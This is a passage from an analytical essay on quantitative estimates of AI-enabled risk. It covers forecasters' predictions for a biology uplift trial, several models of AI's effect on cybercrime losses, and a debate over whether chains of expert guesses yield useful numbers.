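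| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them. Expertise made less difference in a larger comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

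Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the case where a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. On this view, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an outbreak depends on much more than laboratory skill.

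None of this shows whether 0.3% is correct. A year without an epidemic is almost equally likely whether the true risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, so nobody can score the forecasts by waiting to see what happens. Accurate forecasts of test scores and trial results are evidence that someone reasons well about AI, but estimating the chance of a rare attack is a different task.

### Models of AI-enabled cybercrime

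There is far more data on cybercrime, yet recent models of AI's effect on it still depend mainly on judgement. Murray and colleagues built nine models, covering attacks from simple phishing to state espionage, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each one. They used police, government and industry figures for the baseline without AI. To estimate AI's effect, they asked questions such as how likely a ransomware gang would be to get into a small firm's network if the gang had an AI system that could solve hacking puzzles up to a given difficulty.

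They asked 43 experts for these estimates, and nine agreed. The nine experts covered only one of the models, ransomware attacks on small firms, because that model by itself required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) develops the same idea into a fuller procedure, in which the simulated experts share their reasons and revise their estimates.

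On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Agreement on probabilities therefore doesn't mean that simulated experts can replace human ones. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had ignored the baseline.

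In the models, AI raised expected losses in seven of the nine kinds of attack and lowered them in two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Part of that decrease seems to come from an error in the method. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $41 million, for an average of $5 million. If a simulated expert estimates that with AI it will cost "between $1 million and $3 million", the estimate leaves out the rare huge loss, and AI seems to cut the average to about $2 million. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way, and they advise against basing decisions on the study's exact numbers.

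Anterola and colleagues produced a single dollar figure. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime. They started from the $500 billion baseline of Lukosiute and colleagues and divided it among ten kinds of attack, choosing numbers that would add up to the total. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success, or $80 billion. They then assumed that AI adds a fifth more attempts, which succeed 12% of the time:

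**0.2 × 80 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion**

Anterola and colleagues say that the fifth and the 12% are their own illustrative values, which nobody has measured. The calculation also assumes that AI does not help existing attackers. If their success rate rose from 10% to 12% as well, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion.

The researchers took only one capability from a test, the success rate of intrusions into large companies. They used 60% because Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. When they multiplied estimates for the separate steps, they got 8.4%, and they leave this sevenfold difference unresolved. Using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion. If the model had failed every attempt, the total would still be $49.9 billion, so nearly three quarters of the estimate does not depend on the test.

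Other assumptions affect the result more. Raising the baseline from $100 billion to $1 trillion raises the result from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. Anterola and colleagues also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defences removed half of the added harm from phishing and the other common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, covers only worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer without anyone's help, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. The researchers studied past worms and concluded that the main obstacle is finding a flaw that lets one spread through widely used software. They also ran a small pilot survey of security experts and forecasters. Respondents thought the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple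 if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to exploit such flaws. This estimate is easier to check than one for all cybercrime, because testers can find out whether a model gives people that ability.

A fourth estimate comes from asking experts to forecast total losses directly instead of estimating each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, a difference of 52%. But the slow scenario also includes capable AI assistants, so the 52% leaves out whatever losses AI adds even when progress is slow.

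### Is a number made of guesses better than no number?

Critics of these models object that multiplying guesses produces falsely precise results, such as $67.9 billion. If each of six steps could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of five or six if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 64 if they are all in the same direction.

The usual reply is that a government or company has to decide anyway. If it releases a model without estimating the harm, it is still assuming that the harm is acceptable, but nobody can see or criticise that assumption. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by the team behind the nine models, gives an example from nuclear safety. In 1975 US regulators published their first systematic estimate of the chance of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulators partly withdrew their support in 1979. But in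 that estimate the regulators had correctly identified seemingly minor failures as a major source of risk, and such failures started the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The comparison with nuclear power is only partly convincing. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, and it doesn't behave differently when an operator installs a better alarm, whereas attackers adapt. In the discussion below the post, a critic called Fabien argued that attacks could multiply if they became very profitable, or bring diminishing returns as defenders responded, and that a fixed chain of probabilities leaves this out. He thought asking experts directly about total damage would be more accurate, since they could take such reactions into account.

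The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each imagines a different scenario when asked a broad one. They cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but conceded that this might not hold for their models. Fabien answered that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model, and the calculation then hides the largest uncertainty.

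That last point seems right, and it is a reason to ask both kinds of question. If the chain gives $50 billion and the same experts' direct estimates centre on $10 billion, either the model leaves out something the experts consider important, or the experts have not thought through what their own answers imply. The team said they would like to make this comparison but had lacked the time and the money to pay enough experts.
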